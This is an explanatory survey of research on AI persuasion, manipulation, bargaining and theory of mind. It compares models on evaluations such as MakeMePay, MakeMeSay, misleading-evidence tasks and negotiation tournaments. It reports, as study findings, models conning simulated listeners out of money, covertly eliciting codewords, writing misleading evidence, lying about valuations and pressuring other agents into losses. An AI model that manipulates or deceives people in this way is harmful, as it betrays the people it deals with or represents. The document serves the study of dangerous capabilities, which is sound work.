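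In MakeMePay, one model plays a con artist and tries to get money from a second model, which has just received an imaginary $100 and has instructions to be sensible with it. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025) gives two scores: the share of conversations in which the con artist gets any payment, and the share of all the available money it collects. A different model leads on each score. GPT-4.5 received a payment in 57% of its conversations, more than any other model in the comparison, partly by asking for only $2 or $3. If every payment had been $3, it would have collected just 1.7% of the money. Deep research, an agent that OpenAI built on one of its reasoning models, collected the highest share, 21%.

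### GPT-4.5 and OpenAI's reasoning models

GPT-4.5 is a useful test case because OpenAI improved it mostly through more pre-training and new ways of training it to converse, rather than the reinforcement learning used for its reasoning models. It was the company's largest language model when it came out in February 2025. If a single ability underlies both social and technical skill, the models that were better at programming should also have been better at manipulation.

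| Test | GPT-4.5 | Deep research |
|---|---|---|
| MakeMeSay: games won against GPT-4o | 72% | 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified: software faults fixed | 38% | about 68% |
| Multi-step computing tasks, such as setting up a server | 40% | 78% |
| SWE-Lancer: freelance programming tasks completed | 20% | about 46% |
| Coding questions from OpenAI's job interviews | 79% | 79% |

Deep research did worse than the older GPT-4o at MakeMeSay, while GPT-4.5 was only a few points better than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI found that GPT-4.5 does not refuse to play MakeMeSay, so refusals don't explain the gap, at least for that model. The two skills clearly did not improve together, which suggests that training on checkable answers can greatly improve programming without improving this kind of manipulation as much.

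This comparison covers only one pair of models, GPT-4.5 and deep research. Deep research was trained to investigate questions and write reports, which may have made it poor at conversation regardless of its reasoning ability. GPT-4.5 did slightly better than o1, a reasoning model, on the freelance programming tasks, so it was not behind on every technical test. Winning at MakeMeSay is also different from persuading people. In the British trial of 19 models, GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions less than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o did.

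OpenAI's later results don't extend the comparison because the company stopped tracking persuasion as a risk. Its *o3 and o4-mini System Card* lists only biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Successive models at xAI and Google

At xAI, MakeMeSay scores fell between two generations while technical scores rose. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) compares Grok 4.20 with Grok 4, using results from before the company applied its safeguards. The win rate against a small Grok model dropped from 13% to 8%. Success on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 43% to 53%, and accuracy on multi-step gene-cloning questions rose from 45% to 67%. The card doesn't give the number of games, so the drop could be due to chance, but there is no sign that persuasion improved along with technical skill. These win rates can't be compared with OpenAI's, because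 the listener was a different model.

Google DeepMind measures how often a model tries to manipulate separately from how well it succeeds. Its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) measures attempts partly with an automated test, in which a chatbot plays a user who has to make a decision and the researchers count the manipulative tactics the tested model uses. Gemini 3 Pro used such tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, both when instructed to persuade and when asked only to help the user decide.

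The company ran a study with 610 people, some of whom talked to a model while others read flashcards with common arguments. Both Gemini models changed people's beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did on most measures, but the difference between the two models was not statistically significant. In the same report, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models.

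The study was too small to show that persuasiveness had not changed. Only the 421 people in one condition talked to a model that tried to persuade them. Even if that many had talked to each model, the standard error of the difference between two models would be about 1.7 points on a 100-point scale, again assuming a standard deviation of 25 points. An improvement of 3 points would usually have gone undetected.

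Models' willingness to persuade can also change quickly from one release to the next. The *Attempt to Persuade Eval* (APE) records whether models try to persuade users on harmful topics. In August 2025, even the most cautious model tested tried in about a quarter of cases on clearly harmful topics. A few months later, according to FAR.AI's *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never did, while Gemini had become more willing. A test that scores refusals as failures would have shown a sharp drop in persuasive ability for GPT and Claude.

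### Nine tests on fifteen models

Developers use different listeners, prompts and scoring rules, so their results are hard to combine. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, 2026) adapted nine published tests to a common setup and ran them on the same fifteen models. The models ranged from Mistral 7B, a small open model from 2023, to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1 mini simulated every listener, and GPT-4o was the judge in tests that needed one.

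The tests use different units, such as dollars and questionnaire points, so the researchers compared the models' rankings across tests. Spearman's rank correlation (ρ) is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, about 0 when the orders are unrelated, and −1 when one order is the reverse of the other.

One test, in which a model argues for a wrong answer in a group debate, gave inconsistent results, partly because a length limit cut messages short. Across the other eight, the correlation between pairs of tests averaged only 0.25, and the highest was 0.73. Over all nine tests, seven models took first place, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. Noise explains little of this disagreement. When the researchers split each test's items into random halves, the two halves ranked the models very similarly on most of the eight tests, and correcting for measurement error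 raised the average correlation only to 0.29.

To see whether the rankings followed general capability, Dementaviciute and colleagues also tested every model on 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers knowledge and reasoning, and on the 541 prompts of IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions exactly. They put both results on a common scale and averaged them into a capability score.

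| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win a listener's support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one debate argument over another, for a judge | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human's text more persuasive, as rated by a scoring program trained on human judgements | 0.58 |
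| MakeMeSay | Get a listener to say a codeword without noticing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request, for a judge | 0.50 |
| MakeMePay | Con a listener out of money | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer to a factual question | −0.57 |

With only fifteen models, a random ordering would produce a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 about 95% of the time. Five of the tests are above that range, and False Claim is just below it. More capable models therefore persuade better on most tasks that involve honest argument. In the two tasks that break this pattern, the model has to cheat or mislead someone.

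### What remains after removing capability

Two persuasion tests could agree just because both reward general capability. A partial correlation estimates how far they would still agree among equally capable models. For tests A and B and capability score C, the formula is

ρ(AB·C) = [ρ(AB) − ρ(AC) × ρ(BC)] / √{[1 − ρ(AC)²] × [1 − ρ(BC)²]}

The product in the numerator is the correlation that A and B would have if capability were the only thing linking them. Subtracting it leaves the part of their correlation that capability can't explain, and dividing by the denominator rescales the result to the range −1 to 1.

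The Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat tests have a correlation of 0.56 with each other. Subjective Opinion has a correlation of 0.90 with capability, and Reduce Meat has one of 0.63. Controlling for capability, the partial correlation between the two tests is (0.56 − 0.90 × 0.63) / √(0.19 × 0.603) = −0.007 / 0.339, or −0.02 (−0.01 from the unrounded data). Capability can therefore account for all of the apparent agreement between them.

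For False Claim and Reduce Meat, the adjustment works in the opposite direction. Their raw correlation is −0.11, and their correlations with capability are −0.57 and 0.63 respectively. The partial correlation is therefore (−0.11 + 0.57 × 0.63) / √(0.675 × 0.603), or 0.39. Among models of similar capability, those that did better on one test tended to do better on the other. The raw correlation doesn't show this because more capable models tended to score higher on Reduce Meat and lower on False Claim. The estimate is rough, since the standard error of a partial correlation with fifteen models is about 0.3.

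Controlling for capability lowers the average correlation between pairs of the eight tests from 0.25 to 0.15. Controlling for a random ordering of the models instead would be unlikely to produce a drop that large. The tests mostly stop correlating with each other after the adjustment for capability, which suggests that persuasion is not a single skill distinct from capability.

The 0.90 for Subjective Opinion may reflect that persuading someone on a political question depends on knowledge and reasoning. Or GPT-4.1 mini may be persuaded by any text that is relevant, well organised and follows the instructions, in which case the test measures basic competence. Hackenburg and colleagues' trial of single messages raised the same doubt, because basic task completion accounted for most of the larger models' advantage.

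### Capable models that decline

The negative correlation for False Claim mostly reflects how willing models were to write misleading text, not how well they could do it. Each model was asked to write 1,320 paragraphs of misleading evidence, using eleven persuasion strategies on each of 120 questions. Claude Fable 5.1 declined 84% of the time, either by refusing outright or by writing something that didn't support the false claim. EXAONE 4.0.1, a 32-billion-parameter model from LG, declined only 12% of the time. More capable models declined more often (ρ = 0.76), and models that declined more often scored lower (ρ = −0.81).

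GPT-5.6 Sol shows how this distorts a score. It almost never refused openly, but it corrected the false claim in 64% of its paragraphs. When it did argue as asked, the listener accepted the false answer 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models. If the corrections misled nobody, its overall success rate would be about 33% (0.36 × 91%). A model that complied 88% of the time and had the median success rate would score higher, at about 55% (0.88 × 63%), despite being less persuasive when it complied.

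Counting only the paragraphs that supported the false claim reversed the ranking, so that more capable models scored higher. The test's average agreement with the other seven tests also rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This is some of the best available evidence that a model can score low on manipulation and still be highly capable of it.

It may overstate the point, however, because each model in effect chose which false claims to defend. A model might correct obvious falsehoods and argue only for obscure ones, which the listener is more likely to believe anyway. Its success rate would then look better than that of a model that defended everything. Comparing models only on questions where all of them complied would help. Developers could do better by testing a model before its final safety training.

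Refusals also affected the other tests. The researchers scored a refusal as zero, the same as an attempt that persuaded nobody. Leaving out refused and empty attempts raised the average agreement between tests from 0.25 to 0.34. Claude Fable 5.1 accounted for more than half of that change because it refused every game of MakeMeSay, which GPT-4.5 had played without objection. Differences in scores between companies' models can therefore reflect willingness as well as ability.

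Two of the stronger models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-OSS-120B (an open model from OpenAI), refused nearly every time in MakeMePay. The test's correlation of −0.04 with capability is therefore poor evidence that skill at fraud is unrelated to capability.

### Little agreement about the strongest models

The correlation between tests averaged 0.25 overall, but it averaged 0.35 among the ten smaller models, which the researchers ran on their own machines, and 0.00 among the five largest, which they accessed through the developers' services. Most tests rank the weakest models near the bottom but rank the rest differently.

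The shared-base hypothesis predicts this pattern, but refusals would produce a similar one because the most capable models refuse most often. With only five models of similar ability, the result is weak evidence for or against the hypothesis.

A separate comparison from the Shanghai AI Laboratory also found that more capable models aren't reliably the most persuasive. In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had ten models try to reverse a simulated voter's attitude on an issue in one task and influence a vote in another. GPT-5.2, then a recent OpenAI reasoning model, came last in both tasks, as measured by average attitude change and success in the vote. Seed-OSS-36B, a much smaller open model from ByteDance, came third in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was second at changing attitudes but seventh at influencing votes. The rank correlation between the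 two tasks works out at only 0.47 across the ten models.

The success rates don't distinguish failed attempts from half-hearted ones, so GPT-5.2 may have been reluctant rather than unskilled. The simulated voter was also easy to persuade: every model shifted the voter's attitude in the intended direction in at least 82% of conversations, and two did so in 98.8%. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment on people in which more capable models were clearly more persuasive, but the test with the simulated voter did not reproduce that result.

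### How often models manipulate

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested whether a model's willingness to manipulate is stable enough that researchers could measure it once and adjust all the model's scores. They placed six models in several situations where manipulation could help them, including dividing a sum of money, selling a defective product and scoring job-style candidates on a committee while secretly favouring one of them. They also varied the instructions, the rewards and how much a model needed to manipulate to succeed, for 13,590 runs in all.

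How much a model manipulated in one situation, relative to the other models, barely predicted how it ranked in another. When the instructions permitted manipulation, the average rank correlation across the five main situations was 0.055, and four of the ten pairwise correlations were negative. The model that manipulated most in a debate, where it had to convince a jury of something false, manipulated least as a seller. The correlation between those two rankings was −0.54.

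No single pair deserves much weight, because the standard error of a rank correlation with six models is about 0.45, so −0.54 could easily be chance. The average over ten pairs is more informative, though all ten use the same six models. The scores also measure different things, since most count manipulative acts, while the debate score depends on whether the jury changes its mind, which takes skill as well as willingness.

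The money-splitting task suggests one way reasoning ability affects willingness to lie. Each model stated how much it valued the money and could gain a larger share by exaggerating. When the researchers added a penalty so large that lying could never be profitable, the five reasoning models almost stopped lying. Llama 3.3 70B, the only model without reasoning training, lied about as often as before. Zaman and colleagues think Llama wasn't weighing the penalty against the gain. If so, a model that reasons better may look more honest when lying is unprofitable and less honest when it is profitable, even if its skill at persuasion is unchanged.

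### How far the stand-ins can be trusted

A simulated listener's resistance depends heavily on how researchers set it up. In Benign Request, the listener agreed to almost everything until its instructions told it to resist. Reduce Meat used two invented people, one easy to persuade and one hard, and models that were more persuasive with one tended to be somewhat less persuasive with the other (ρ = −0.30 across fifteen models). Training also affects resistance. Ordinary chat models are trained to be agreeable, though people in an argument often aren't. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to hold its position, which cut the average change in its opinions by 62% without making it worse on general benchmarks.

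Models also tend to weigh evidence more evenly than people do. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave models evidence from historical trials at London's Old Bailey and tracked how strongly they believed the defendant was guilty. Without special instructions, the larger models followed Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability given new evidence, moderately closely. People often depart from it, for example by clinging to their first opinion or favouring the conclusion they want. Small models trained to persuade several kinds of simulated decision-maker, including biased ones, changed beliefs by 2.5% to 12% more than models trained only on listeners that followed Bayes' rule. A test with a single, fairly rational listener may therefore miss how well a model adapts to different people,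 which is arguably the most social part of persuasion.

Dementaviciute and colleagues checked some of their choices. They repeated two tests with a Claude model as the listener and got similar rankings (ρ = 0.77 and 0.83). On Rationale, the only test with published human verdicts, the judge agreed with people 77% of the time. Using one listener throughout should have made the tests agree more, so their disagreement is probably real. But eight usable tests are too few to establish why they disagree. The tests of honest argument agreed fairly well with each other and the tests of manipulation did not, but this difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for having tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests.

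The capability score is also an imperfect measure of technical skill. It includes no programming or advanced mathematics, and half of it measures instruction following, which helps with any role-playing task. It also barely separates the strongest models. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol both got 91.7% on the MMLU-Pro questions, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 90.7%. Harder tests such as FrontierMath could separate those three, but the smallest models would probably score close to zero, so no single technical test is likely to rank all fifteen models.

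## Bargaining experiments between AI agents

When two models bargain with each other, researchers can score them by the terms of the deal, without needing a judge to rate the arguments or a simulated listener to report a change of mind. That makes negotiation the easiest form of social skill to test and the one most like a technical benchmark. The drawback of this resemblance is that a model may bargain well mainly by calculating well.

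### Creating value and claiming it

Suppose a seller will accept no less than $40 for a bicycle and a buyer will pay no more than $100. These limits are their reservation prices, and each side keeps its own secret. If they fail to agree, neither gains anything. If they agree, they gain $60 between them, and the price only settles who gets how much. At $85, the seller gains $45 and the buyer $15. For a buyer's limit b, a seller's limit s and a price p, the seller's share is

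(p − s) / (b − s)

which here is 45/60, or 75%.

Now suppose the seller could deliver the bicycle at a cost of $5, and delivery is worth $25 to the buyer. A deal that includes delivery is worth 60 + 25 − 5, or $80, to the two of them. If they agree on $95 with delivery, the seller gains $50 and the buyer $30. Both do better than before, even though the seller's share has dropped to 62.5%. A pair that never brought up delivery would create only 75% of the possible value.

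Researchers can score whether a deal happens, how much joint value it creates and how the two sides split that value. Finding a delivery option that suits both sides better creates value, while pushing up the price claims more of it for the seller. A model can be good at one and poor at the other. In many experiments price is the only thing to discuss, so the agents can create value only by reaching a deal.

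### Project Deal

The agents in Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) bargained over real belongings. In December 2025 the company recruited 69 of its employees and gave each $100 to spend. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, and at what prices. Each person's AI agent then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on the company's messaging system without consulting that person.

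Anthropic ran this market four times in parallel. In two runs, Claude Opus 4.5, then its best model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The real run, one of the two all-Opus ones, produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the participants later met and exchanged the goods.

| Outcome | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 |
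|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more |
| Chance that a listed item sold | 6.6 percentage points higher (not statistically significant) |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |

The average item sold for about $20, so an Opus agent earned a seller roughly 13% of that price and saved a buyer roughly 12%. Some gaps between the models were much wider. An Opus agent sold a lab-grown ruby for $65 after asking $60 and attracting several bidders. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35 after the buyer haggled.

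Anthropic assigned the models at random but not the trades. If Opus agents were better at finding keen buyers, some of the price gap comes from searching rather than haggling. Anthropic warns that its estimates may be too high for this reason.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made little difference. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. Once Anthropic allowed for that, the gain shrank to about $1 and was no longer significant. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than other buyers. Participants chose their own instructions, so this is weaker evidence than the comparison of models.

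People with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. Participants rated the fairness of deals made by Opus at 4.05 on average and deals made by Haiku at 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 is even-handed. Of the 28 people represented by Opus in one mixed market and by Haiku in another, 17 preferred the outcome of their Opus run and 11 preferred their Haiku run. This split could easily arise by chance, but 28 people are too few to rule out a moderate preference for Opus. Participants could also compare all four sets of results when they answered, which a customer with a single agent could not do.

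When a large and a small model come from one family, differences between companies in character training or in strictness about manipulation are less likely to explain the result. But Opus 4.5 is also better than Haiku on technical tests. Project Deal therefore shows that bargaining improves with general capability within a family, which fits a single underlying ability and separate ones equally well. It can't show whether Opus read the other agents better, had a better idea of what a ruby is worth, or kept better track of the bids. Haiku may also have been more willing to give way. To isolate social skill, researchers would need two models that perform equally on technical tests but differ in how well they bargain.

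### Stronger models create more value

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) had models negotiate a deal more complicated than a price. A supplier makes a product for $30 a unit, a retailer sells it for $60, and they have to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The retailer knows whether demand will be high, around 80 units, or low, around 40, while the supplier knows only that both are equally likely. The payment divides the value they create, and the quantity determines how much there is, because too small an order loses sales and too large a one leaves unsold stock.

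The researchers ran 9,840 negotiations with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, which makes Qwen. They sorted each company's models into a flagship, a mid-tier model and an older baseline. These are the results when each model bargained with a copy of itself.

| Tier | Joint value created, as a share of the maximum | Average rounds | Deals in which one side lost money |
|---|---|---|---|
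| Flagship | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Mid-tier | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Baseline | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |

Liang and Xu conclude that more capable models create more joint value, but that capability has little effect on how the two sides divide it. All the experimental factors together explained only 7% of the variation in joint value between negotiations, and the model's tier accounted for 66% of that explained variation. Tier mattered even less for the split. The strongest influence there was patience, meaning how much value each side was told it would lose with every extra round.

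The contrast between creating and dividing value partly reflects the experiment's design. A model that bargains with its own copy can't gain a larger share by negotiating better, because its opponent is equally skilled. When the researchers paired GPT-5.2 with the smaller GPT-5-mini, the stronger model took 64.8% of the value as seller and 52.3% as buyer, an average of 58.6%, where equal bargainers would average 50%. Within one family, the more capable model creates more value and also claims more of it, as in Project Deal.

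The pattern is less clear across companies. Averaged over both roles, Gemini 3 Pro took 57.3% of the value against the other two flagships, GPT-5.2 took 49.0% and Qwen3-Max took 43.7%. Gemini opened by claiming between 82% and 92% for itself. As a seller, Qwen3-Max mostly added a margin to its costs, and it kept only 27.3%. Liang and Xu take this as a sign that a company's bargaining style can override capability. However, "flagship" only means the top of a company's own range, and they did not test the models' technical skill separately, so Qwen3-Max may have lost because it was the weakest of the three.

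### A tournament over price

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) gives a cleaner look at claiming. Five models from 2025 haggled over consumer goods in 15,000 negotiations, with every model playing every other model, and itself, as both buyer and seller. In a third of the negotiations, no price could suit both sides, so the right result was no deal. For the rest, the researchers multiplied each model's average share of the gains by the proportion of negotiations that ended in a deal.

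| Model | Score as buyer | Score as seller |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 46.3% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.4% | 66.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 33.1% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 32.1% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21.0% | 54.7% |

Sellers did better than buyers throughout, probably because they named the first price. OpenAI's o3 opened at about three times the lowest price it would accept, while the other models opened at about twice theirs. It then lowered its price faster than any of them and still closed 95.6% of its possible sales. All five models had instructions that recommended ambitious openings and shrinking concessions, so o3's advantage came from carrying out the tactic better.

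o3 also pressured other models into mistakes. When no sensible deal existed, sellers facing o3 sold at a loss 5% of the time overall, and GPT-4.1 did so 11.5% of the time. With any other buyer, the overall rate was at most 0.4%.

The two reasoning models at the top fit the idea that bargaining improves with technical skill, but Gemini 2.5 Flash does not. It is also a reasoning model, yet it came last as a buyer, behind the non-reasoning models GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3. It conceded fastest but still reached the fewest deals, 86.4% of those available.

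Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small open models, Qwen3 8B and 14B, first to imitate negotiations that a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, had conducted with itself. Against GPT-4.1, the 8B model's share as a buyer rose from 22.4% to 40.8%, and it closed more deals, so its overall score rose from about 12% to 28%. The 14B model learned to hold out too long. As a seller, it closed 97.3% of possible deals before imitation training and 49.3% after.

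Reinforcement learning against GPT-4.1 then undid most of this. The 14B seller again closed 99% of its deals, but its share returned to 40.2%, almost exactly where it had started. A model earned nothing on the bargain if it walked away or accepted a loss, but something for nearly any other deal, so it learned to close. Modest post-training therefore changes bargaining style a great deal, as the hypothesis of a shared base with separate skills on top would predict. The researchers tested only bargaining, so the results don't show whether mathematics or coding ability also changed.

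### Knowing what the other side wants

A good negotiator finds out what the other side cares about and uses that knowledge to bargain. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) separated these two steps in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*. Their agents negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, colour, warranty and delivery date, and each agent had its own private weights for the terms. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both agents a ranked list of the other's priorities. They also read the agents' written reasoning to see what each believed about its opponent.

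The informed agents understood their opponents well. By the middle of a negotiation, more than 70% of the priorities that informed buyers attributed to the seller were correct. The table shows that this understanding did little to improve the agents' deals. A score of 0 means the agent did no better than its walk-away point, and 1 means it got its ideal deal.

| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's result | Seller's result |
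|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 |

When only the seller had the information, the buyer gained from it. The seller's loss was within the margin of error, but there was no sign that the seller benefited. Sellers used the information to offer buyers what they wanted and rarely asked for anything in return. The final price differed by less than $1,000 between cases where the seller gave up its preferred model or interior and cases where the buyer did.

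A template that made agents name something to concede and something to demand before each offer did not help either. Among informed agents, it raised the share of failed negotiations from 13% to 20% and did not bring deals any closer to the best available ones.

In this experiment, understanding the other side did not lead to influence over it. One possible reason is lack of ability. Another is that developers train assistants to please the person they are talking to, which is a bad habit in bargaining. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) suggests that this kind of training may explain why AI negotiators concede early. If so, some of the weakness comes from unwillingness to bargain hard, and a developer could remove that part without making the model more capable. Cosentino and colleagues ran their main experiments on a single model, Qwen3-235B, so the results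 can't show whether the gap between understanding and bargaining narrows as models improve.

### First offers and even splits

In the car negotiations, the final price depended much more on the first price mentioned than on how important price was to either side. *The Illusion of Rationality* (Ríos, Manrique et al., 2025) found the same in stronger models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 bargained with itself, the rank correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.78, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro it was 0.91. Sellers also tended to open at round numbers such as 50, whatever the item had cost them.

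A correlation like this doesn't prove bias, because a higher opening price will lead to a higher final price if two copies of a model concede at the same pace. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence because they set the opening price of a camera themselves. Raising it from $520 to $550 raised the final price by $5 to $15 for three older Gemini models. Opening high, as o3 does, would exploit an opponent that is influenced by the first number in this way.

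Better models still beat weaker ones despite the bias. Of the six models Ríos and colleagues tested, only Gemini 2.5 Pro earned more than its opponents as both buyer and seller. But bargaining skill did not always match general capability. GPT-4.1 mini did much worse than GPT-4.1, although Ríos and colleagues note that the two score similarly on general benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller but a poor buyer. Results for an earlier generation of models were also uneven. On Oh and colleagues' combined bargaining score, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 1.38 and the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash 1.04, but GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo all scored about 1.25.

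Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) go further in *LLM Rationalis?* and say that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. They compared people with four OpenAI models in a house sale where the seller would take at least $225,000 and the buyer would pay at most $235,000. People typically settled in the middle, at $230,000. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini settled at the seller's minimum, o4-mini at $226,300, and GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model, at $228,500.

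This evidence can't support so broad a claim. All four models are small and cheap, and each bargained with itself. Any price in the range creates the same $10,000 of joint value, so a lopsided price means the seller did badly and the buyer did equally well. Shah and colleagues have better evidence of poor bargaining in how the models handled leverage. Sellers in a weak position still opened at the top of the range, and some revealed their minimum price early, against their instructions. People adjusted to the situation more smoothly.

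Models also divide value more evenly than purely self-interested bargainers would. In Liang and Xu's experiment, bargaining theory predicts that an impatient buyer facing a patient seller will get about 13% of the value, but models in that role got 40%. For a patient buyer facing an impatient seller, theory predicts 91%, and the models got 71%. The models may have learned a norm of fair division from human text, which would make them more cooperative but less effective at bargaining for the people they represent.

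### Coordination

Both sides in a negotiation want a quick deal, but they have to agree on one of many acceptable versions. In theory, the buyers and sellers in Liang and Xu's experiment should need 1.25 rounds on average. The models needed about three, and the flagship models took longest. After the researchers subtracted the value lost to delay, the flagships lost their advantage. They kept 65.3% of the possible value, compared with 68.0% for the mid-tier models and 65.4% for the baseline models. Larger Qwen3 models were not consistently quicker than smaller ones.

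When GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer before each offer, negotiations took fewer rounds, but the number of deals, the joint value before delay costs and the split did not change significantly. Larger models, by contrast, found better terms but did not find them sooner, so neither scale nor added reasoning reliably improved coordination. Stronger reasoners also did not converge on a common way to play. In the games that Ríos and colleagues ran, each model kept its own style.

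### How much of the score is mathematics

These experiments partly measure arithmetic. Liang and Xu's retailers must estimate their revenue under uncertain demand to tell a good contract from a bad one. In 109 of the 138 loss-making deals, the buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. The two models without reasoning training made most of these mistakes. GPT-4o mini's negotiations ended in a loss for one side 36% of the time, and Qwen2.5-14B's did so 20% of the time. The rate for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is in the same tier but can reason, was 2.9%, and it created as much joint value as Qwen3-Max. Much of the gap between tiers in creating value therefore seems to be another measure of technical skill.

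Conversation had little effect on the outcomes. When Liang and Xu restricted the models to exchanging numbers, joint value fell from 95.4% to 92.8% of the maximum, and most models split the value much as before. A bargainer can still apply pressure with numbers alone, by opening high or refusing to move. But because removing words changed the results so little, the test is a poor measure of how well a model persuades people through conversation.

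Claiming value is harder to explain as arithmetic. In the price tournament, a model only had to subtract one number from another, and it was instructed to do so before every offer. When a deal was possible, the models accepted a loss less than 1% of the time, but their average shares as buyers ranged from 24% to 47%. Planning could explain some of that variation, since making an ambitious first offer and conceding in measured steps takes foresight, as chess does. A willingness to disappoint the other side, which mathematics tests don't require, could also explain some of it.

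Models don't always use the best strategy, even when there is a known one. Albayaydh and Zhao ran auctions in which a bidder can do no better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to it. One model did so in all 30 trials and another in only one, though the second model's bids were close to that value and the item always went to the right bidder.

A sharper test would use models with similar scores on technical benchmarks and give each agent a tool that lists what every possible contract is worth to it. Any difference in the shares they won would then be hard to attribute to differences in calculating ability.

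## Tests of social understanding

In the car-sale negotiations, agents that knew what the other side wanted gained little from it. Researchers usually test social understanding on its own, with written questions about what a character believes, wants or feels. Like mathematics problems, most of these questions have a right answer.

### A false-belief question and a harder variant

Adu puts a flower in a chest and goes to school. While he is away, Lin moves the flower to a suitcase and leaves for a swimming class. Adu comes home without knowing any of this. Where will he look for the flower?

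The answer is the chest, because Adu didn't see Lin move the flower. Someone who reports the flower's actual location will say the suitcase. The question tests whether a reader can keep a person's belief separate from the facts, which children typically begin to do around age four. Psychologists call it a false-belief test. Second-order questions ask what one character thinks another believes, and some tests for language models go up to the fourth order (what Adu thinks Lin thinks Mia thinks Sam believes).

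A small change makes the question harder. Suppose Adu leaves the flower on top of the chest, and Lin moves it to the top of the suitcase. Adu will now see the flower as soon as he walks in, so "the chest" is the wrong answer. A model that has only learned the usual pattern, in which the person who was away looks in the old place, will still give that answer.

In 2023, the psychologist Michal Kosinski suggested that theory of mind might have emerged spontaneously in large language models, and researchers have argued about this since. In his published results, GPT-4 solved 75% of false-belief tasks, about as many as a six-year-old, and earlier models solved far fewer. Strachan and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on several psychological tests, though it had trouble spotting social blunders. But Tomer Ullman, another psychologist, had already shown that a GPT-3 model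 could pass the standard questions and then fail when he changed a detail, such as by making a container transparent.

In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) repeated Ullman's exercise on newer models. They wrote new stories because the models might have seen his in training. The table gives each model's average over 14 questions about seven altered stories, with half marks for partly correct answers. The right-hand column excludes two stories in which the flower stays in plain view, including the one about the top of the chest.

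| Model | All seven stories | Without the two flower-in-view stories |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning on | 71% | 100% |
| GPT-5 | 68% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 64% | 90% |
| Grok 3 mini | 64% | 90% |
| Claude, reasoning off | 50% | 70% |

Models now handle most of Ullman's changes fairly well, but nearly all of them failed the two stories in which the flower is in view. GPT-5 got half marks on one of them, and the other models got nothing on either. In its reasoning on the chest story, Claude identified a classic false-belief task and gave the classic answer. De Haan and colleagues suspect that solving it requires picturing the room. The same models did well on a story about a see-through shoe box, but that story states explicitly that the contents are visible. The researchers tested no human participants, so it is also unclear how people would do. The chest story ends by mentioning that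 Adu doesn't know what happened while he was away, which could easily mislead a person too.

### Whether reasoning helps

If social and technical skill come from one ability, reasoning models should be clearly better at theory of mind. Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether they are.

De Haan and colleagues' most direct evidence that reasoning helps is a comparison of the same model, Claude, with and without it. Reasoning raised Claude's score on the altered stories by 21 points, though this was only three more correct answers out of 14. It made little difference on older tests with less tricky wording. They conclude that reasoning makes a model more reliable on questions it was already able to answer. In one story, Jake puts toys in a shoe box and labels it "nike shoes" himself. Without reasoning, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, then corrected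 itself when the researchers asked why.

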